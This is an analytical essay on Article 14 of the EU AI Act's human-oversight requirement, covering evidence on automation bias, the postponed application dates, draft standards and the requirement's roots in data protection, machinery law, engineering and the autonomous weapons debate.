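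Roff and Moyes wanted judgement and intervention to be timely. The Act requires a stop button without stating that the overseer must have time to press it. The first paragraph probably covers this already, because it requires oversight to be effective and oversight that always comes too late is not, though a court may have to confirm that reading.

The AI Act also lacks the personal accountability that Article 36 had demanded. Its fines fall on providers, deployers and other organisations, and Article 14 doesn't make the overseer responsible for anything. This may be an advantage, because making caseworkers personally liable for the software's mistakes would have created the crumple zones that the EGE feared.

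Article 14 sets no minimum level of human control that a system must have to be acceptable. The Act bans some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but because of their effects on people rather than a lack of human control. The other elements from 2016 have counterparts elsewhere in the Act, in Article 13 on transparency and Article 15 on accuracy and robustness.

### Evidence on whether oversight works

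Ben Green argues that most people cannot do what human oversight policies expect of them, and his objection applies directly to Article 14. If overseers tend to accept the machine's mistakes, giving them a stop button and a right to override its output will not help much.

Dratsch and colleagues tested this with radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how likely cancer is, and showed them a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made twelve of the other forty wrong.

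| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the radiologists had relevant training and were free to disagree, but even the most experienced group gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment was small, and its suggestions were wrong in 30 percent of cases, a rate at which a real product would soon lose its users' trust. It is therefore better evidence that experts are subject to automation bias than of how many mistakes they would miss in a hospital. It also suggests that competence helps, since the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones.

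*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's own Joint Research Centre, reports a larger experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow recommendations from an AI system that discriminated as from one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Hiring and lending are high-risk uses under the Act. A person who sees one application at a time often cannot tell that the software treats a whole group worse, and telling them about automation bias would not let them compare groups.

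Defenders of the Act can reply that it does not rely on oversight alone. Article 14(2) aims oversight in particular at risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, which cover data quality, accuracy and robustness. A biased hiring program should fail those requirements before any recruiter uses it. Companies also cannot use human oversight to escape these duties. Arthur Cox, a law firm, notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk.

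This is a good reply to the charge that the Act replaces safe software with a human signature. It is less convincing for the mistakes that remain, which oversight is supposed to catch. For those, much depends on whether anyone must show, as Green proposed, that the planned oversight works.

European standards bodies have begun to write such tests. The table of contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, lists a clause on "testing for automation bias". Other clauses cover the time available to react, overload, and cases where a human cannot technically intervene in real time. The clauses on biometric identification cover the reviewers' competence and independence, and technical measures to prevent the release of unreviewed results.

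The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. These categories are closer to the white paper's forms of oversight than to the HLEG's three terms, but they do not include prior approval, the strictest form in the white paper. If the final standard keeps this structure, it will give providers detailed instructions for monitoring a system and correcting it afterwards, while prior approval will still apply mostly to biometrics.

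A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), defines human oversight as "human control and monitoring of AI systems". So the technical committees treat control as part of oversight, while participants in the Geneva debate have spent years discussing the difference between control, judgement and supervision.

### What applies in December 2026

Article 14 is law, but nobody has to comply with it yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July the EU published a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force three days later, according to Cooley (2026), a law firm. The amendments left the wording of Article 14 unchanged and postponed its application:

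| Systems | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit, public benefits and border control | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The Omnibus explains that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and that keeping the original date would have risked much higher costs. Article 14 will not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation by August 2028.

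A system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption also covers new units of the same model, as long as the provider lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before the deadline. A bank that starts using credit-scoring software in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet Article 14 for that model if the design stays the same. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030, so the city with the benefits software would have to comply by then.

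A related duty, which already applies to all AI systems, requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate systems for them. The Omnibus weakened this duty too, by stating that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Someone who oversees hiring software in December 2026 should therefore have been offered some help in understanding AI, but the Act doesn't yet require the employer to ensure that this person is competent to overrule the software.

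The Commission's guidance is also incomplete. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, published in May 2026, help companies determine whether a system is high-risk. They had been due on 2 February and were open for comment until 23 June, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission planned to develop separate guidelines during 2026 on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of deployers, according to European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. None of the guidelines will be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret "effectively overseen".

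Standards will probably matter more to engineers. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that if a provider follows a harmonised European standard, its system is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023, before the Act was adopted, and amended the request in June 2025 to match the final text. According to the DIN catalogue, the draft on human oversight appeared in Germany on 7 August 2026 and was open for comments until 7 October. A draft does not provide the presumption, so a provider designing a system now has to work from the general wording of Article 14.

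## Other origins of the EU's oversight language

For most clauses of Article 14, the nearest earlier text is a civilian one from 2018 to 2020, usually by the HLEG or the Commission. The ideas were older than these texts. They could have come from the weapons debate, or from law, engineering and medicine, where people had been dealing with similar problems for decades before anyone campaigned against autonomous weapons.

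| Field | Main texts | What they could explain in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive (1995); Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (2016) | The power to override an output; the overseer's competence and authority |
| Product safety | The machinery directives (1989 and 2006) | The stop button; the aim of catching risks that other measures leave over |
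| Engineering | Fitts's list (1951); Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation (1978); Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" (1983) | Monitoring, intervention and automation bias |
| Bioethics | The Oviedo Convention (1997) | The general aim of "human-centric" AI |

### The right to a human decision

In 1978 France barred its courts from judging a person's behaviour on the basis of an automated profile. The EU's 1995 directive went further, giving people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them if it was based solely on automated processing of data about, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work.

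When the Commission first proposed this rule in 1990, it wanted people to be able to take part in decisions that mattered to them. In a 1992 memorandum, it also warned that a computer's result looks so objective that the person using it may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility for the decision. The Commission thus connected over-reliance on machines with human responsibility more than twenty years before Article 36 wrote about weapons.

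*The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) examines the historical roots of these rules and the role of human dignity in them. Its account fits the EGE's demand for "meaningful human intervention and participation", which the group derived from dignity without citing a source. The Commission had spoken of participation in 1990, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive, uses the term "human intervention".

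Article 22 of the GDPR keeps the right established in 1995. Where a contract or the person's consent permits a fully automated decision, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome. The HLEG cited this article in its passage on human agency. *Human Control over Automation* (Koulu 2020) considers it the basis on which the EU began to develop rules on human intervention in AI. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) also treats the GDPR as the law in which Europe embraced such a right, but finds that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely.

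The closest match to the AI Act's wording is in the guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, which the EU's data protection authorities finalised in February 2018, a month before the EGE's statement. They wrote that oversight of a decision must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that whoever carries it out needs the "authority and competence to change the decision". The AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither the 2013 nor the 2016 list of requirements for weapons pairs competence with authority in this way. The authorities also used "meaningful" and "oversight" in the same sentence about civilian software, without mentioning weapons.

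Data protection law explains less about the rest of Article 14. The right in Article 22 of the GDPR belongs to the person affected by a decision and applies only when personal data is processed. Article 14 gives powers to the staff who run a system, and it also covers systems that may process no personal data, such as software that controls a city's water supply. Article 22 does not require anyone to monitor a running system or be able to stop it.

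*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) draws the contrast more sharply, with Article 22 concerning whether a human took part in the decision and Article 14 whether people can effectively oversee the system. On this view, an overseer can step in but need not take part in every decision. If the caseworkers in the benefits office approved all 800 suspensions a month without reading them, a human would take part in every decision, but nobody would be overseeing the software. The paper's reading of Article 22's wording is fair, but the authorities had already ruled out token approval in 2018, so the two laws are closer in practice than this reading suggests.

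They have since moved closer together. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) describes human judgement during design, during live monitoring and after a decision as a safeguard against the risks of automated decisions. This description is too recent to be evidence of where Article 14 came from.

### Emergency stops and leftover risks

The EU's first machinery directive, from 1989, required most machines to have an emergency stop, so that people could avert an actual or impending danger. Under the 2006 version, workers must be able to see the device clearly and reach it quickly, and it must stop the dangerous process without creating additional risks. The AI Act applies the same idea to software by requiring that a system "come to a halt in a safe state".

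Product safety law also explains a clause in Article 14(2) for which the HLEG's guidelines offer only a weak source. The clause aims oversight especially at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. The 2006 machinery directive likewise treats the emergency stop only as a backup to other protective measures. Both laws also use the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and they define it in nearly the same way, as use that the maker did not intend but could expect from ordinary human behaviour. The phrase is distinctive, and the AI Act is built like a product safety law, with conformity assessments and harmonised standards, so the lawmakers almost certainly took it from that tradition, although not necessarily from the machinery directive.

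Machinery law has specified buttons and levers for more than thirty years. Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica find the stop button and the "human–machine interface tools" in Article 14 foreign to the vocabulary of law, but that is true of the law on courts and public offices rather than of law in general.

Machinery law can explain why the AI Act includes a stop button, however, but not how an overseer would know when to press it. An emergency stop on a machine requires very little judgement. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a press can hit the button without understanding how the press works. The Act's overseer must interpret an output that may look normal, such as a fraud score of 83.

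### Pilots, astronauts and undersea robots

Engineers have studied that problem since the mid-twentieth century. Koulu traces human control over automation to American research on aviation safety after the Second World War. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, a former air force officer, edited a report on air traffic control with eleven statements about what humans or machines do better. According to these statements, humans were better at judgement and improvisation, and machines at speed, computation and doing several things at once. Dividing work between humans and machines on this basis became known as function allocation.

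During the Apollo programme, keeping astronauts "in the loop" was also a political choice. Koulu cites the historian David Mindell, who argues that the programme needed a skilled pilot with a hand on the stick to contrast with the supposedly over-automated Soviet enemy.

In 1978 two MIT engineers, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, described ten levels of automation in a study of undersea robots for the US Navy. At the fifth level, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves. At the sixth, it tells the human what it will do in time for the human to stop it. Human Rights Watch used almost the same categories for weapons in 2012, calling them "in the loop" and "on the loop". The loop terms in the weapons debate therefore probably come from engineering, and the HLEG could have picked them up from either field. The American armed forces paid for much of the early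 engineering research, so the two fields were never fully separate, but that research was not about machines choosing whom to attack.

Engineers also learned early that human supervision can work badly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at both, and the better the machine works, the less practice they get. Research on automation bias followed in the 1990s.

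Koulu argues that the EU adopted the early engineers' division between humans and machines and ignored what later researchers had learned about its limits. The HLEG's final guidelines show a trace of the older work. They call for "human-centric design principles" in the "allocation of functions between humans and AI systems" and conclude that humans must oversee work processes. This is Fitts's vocabulary, and it seems a more specific link to engineering than the word "loop". Before Koulu, Jones had made a related complaint about policymakers in general, using Bainbridge's work to argue that laws on automation backfire when policymakers neglect how people and machines depend on each other.

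Koulu's criticism is mostly fair for the documents she examined, which date from 2018 and 2019, although the trial checklist in the HLEG's April 2019 guidelines already included a question about over-reliance on AI at work. The Commission later put automation bias into the AI Act, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) study the legal consequences of that choice in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. The legislative history does not explain why, but the term clearly comes from research on human operators.

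*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) presents three lines of practice that have converged in AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks in many steps. In this account, aviation contributed the user who must prevent unintended harm, autonomous weapons the user who must authorise consequential actions, and machine learning the user whose feedback trains the model. This describes today's agents well but oversimplifies the history, because Sheridan and Verplank's robot already waited for authorisation at the fifth level, decades before the campaign against autonomous weapons.

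### Patients and the primacy of the human being

The December 2018 draft by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence cites the Oviedo Convention, a treaty on biology and medicine that the members of the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU) adopted in 1997. The group presented the convention as a precedent for deriving ethical principles from fundamental rights, and wrote that it had secured the "primacy of the human being" in a time of technological change.

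In the convention, that phrase means that a person's interests prevail over those of society or science alone, although it sounds like a demand for control over machines. For example, doctors may not enrol patients in a trial without their consent just because the results would help others.

The HLEG's ethical principles also came largely from medicine. The group took five principles from the AI4People project, four of which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had proposed for doctors and medical researchers: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being fair. The group's draft uses informed consent to put autonomy into practice, and gives people the right to opt out of an AI system or withdraw from it later.

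Bioethics gives control to the patient, while Article 14 gives it to the staff, whose role is closer to the surgeon's. The household whose benefits are at stake can't use Article 14 to refuse the software or stop it. Bioethics may well explain why European documents on AI put the human being first, and why the EGE, which grew out of a panel on biotechnology, began with dignity, but it explains almost nothing about the powers of an overseer.

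### Scholars on the role of the weapons debate

Scholars give different origins for human oversight partly because they are tracing different things. Jones and Huq trace the right to a human decision to data protection. Koulu traces a method of dividing work between people and machines to aviation, and cites work on autonomous weapons only in a footnote.

Burri discusses the weapons talks in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* but gives them little weight. He argues that ethical norms for AI began with robotics, including a set of British principles from 2010, and then spread through civilian initiatives such as a Stanford study launched in 2014, an open letter from researchers in 2015 and the Asilomar principles of 2017. The CCW talks took place in parallel. Burri writes that AI itself stayed in the background in Geneva for a long time because delegates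 concentrated on physical weapons, and that seven years of discussion produced little except publicity.

Burri is right about what the states in Geneva achieved, but publicity was what the campaigners needed. The EGE and the Parliament took "meaningful human control" from people around the talks rather than from any agreement reached there. Some of the civilian initiatives on his list also dealt with weapons. The Asilomar principles cover both human control and an AI arms race. In 2017 the international trade union federation UNI Global Union published ten principles, including that humans must be in command and that autonomous weapons should be banned. The federation's wording supports the view that "human-in-command" was a workers' term, but its call for a ban also shows that people concerned with civilian AI knew about the campaign.

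Burri and Juliane Beck later wrote a chapter, published in 2024, on the path from "human control" in international law to "human oversight" in the AI Act. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists the chapter in its references.

*Better together* (2025) comes closer to claiming that the EU's oversight language came from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to the article, the legal debate about human oversight of technology has "long echoed in the circles of autonomous weapons". This is a reasonable description of where many lawyers discussed the subject in the 2010s. But lawyers had been discussing automated decisions about people since the 1970s, and a lively debate about weapons doesn't show that the drafters in Brussels were following it.

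Kowalczewska (2024), in *Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence*, compares the AI Act with the Geneva talks and attributes their similarities to shared ethical foundations. In both fields, she argues, people accept that some uses are intolerable and that humans cannot delegate their responsibility to machines. She notes that the military debate puts more emphasis on the user, especially the commander, while the AI Act puts more on the provider. In her account, some influence may also run from civilian to military AI, since the HLEG's principles resonate in the discussions on weapons and the Act's method of grading systems by risk is spreading to military AI.

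Shared foundations would produce similar rules without any borrowing, so Kowalczewska's explanation is hard to test. It does fit the idea's appearance in several separate fields. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) describes human involvement as a theme of EU technology law for two decades, in areas from robotics to online content moderation. The AI Act's rule is broader, and Enqvist's *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act* (2023) calls it the first general requirement of human oversight over AI in European law.

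### Meaningful control and responsibility

The two ideas most plausibly traced to the weapons debate are that human control must be of a certain quality and that moral responsibility depends on it. The word "meaningful" expresses the first idea, since it rules out an operator who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. The older civilian laws had no such test. Under the 1995 directive it mattered whether a decision was *solely* automated, and an emergency stop works no matter who presses it.

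But data protection authorities soon needed a similar test, because without one a bank could have escaped Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign whatever the computer printed. They published their guidelines nearly five years after the first paper by the campaign group Article 36, so they could have borrowed "meaningful" from the campaigners, but there is no sign that they did. The GDPR already entitled people to "meaningful information" about the logic of automated decisions. Article 14 of the AI Act uses "effectively" instead, so even proof that "meaningful" had a military origin would not explain that article.

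The tie between control and responsibility is much older than either debate. Abbink and colleagues connect it to the problem of free will: if God, physics or our genes determine what we do, it is unclear how anyone can fairly blame us for it. Lawyers also use the connection. In international law, for example, a state's responsibility for what others do can depend on whether it had effective control over them.

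The EGE relied on the weapons debate more than any other European body, but it took part of its argument about responsibility from civilian accidents. The phrase "moral crumple zones", which it uses, comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. According to Koulu, Elish developed the concept from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which the operators got the blame for failures partly caused by the systems' design.

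Later work on Article 14 also connects oversight with moral responsibility, but without relying on arguments about weapons. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that a person is an effective overseer if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions for the role. Meeting this standard requires enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts and self-control. For example, a caseworker who can stop the system but cannot see the files would not be an effective overseer.

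The weapons debate better explains how these ideas came together in one phrase that could apply to any machine. Data protection law applies only to personal data, and machinery law only to machines that can injure someone. The EGE's principle has neither limit, because it makes human control a condition of moral responsibility for whatever an "autonomous" system does. The Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots was about as broad, but it focused more on safety and who pays for damage. Article 14 has some of that breadth, but it covers only high-risk systems and leaves out the moral argument.
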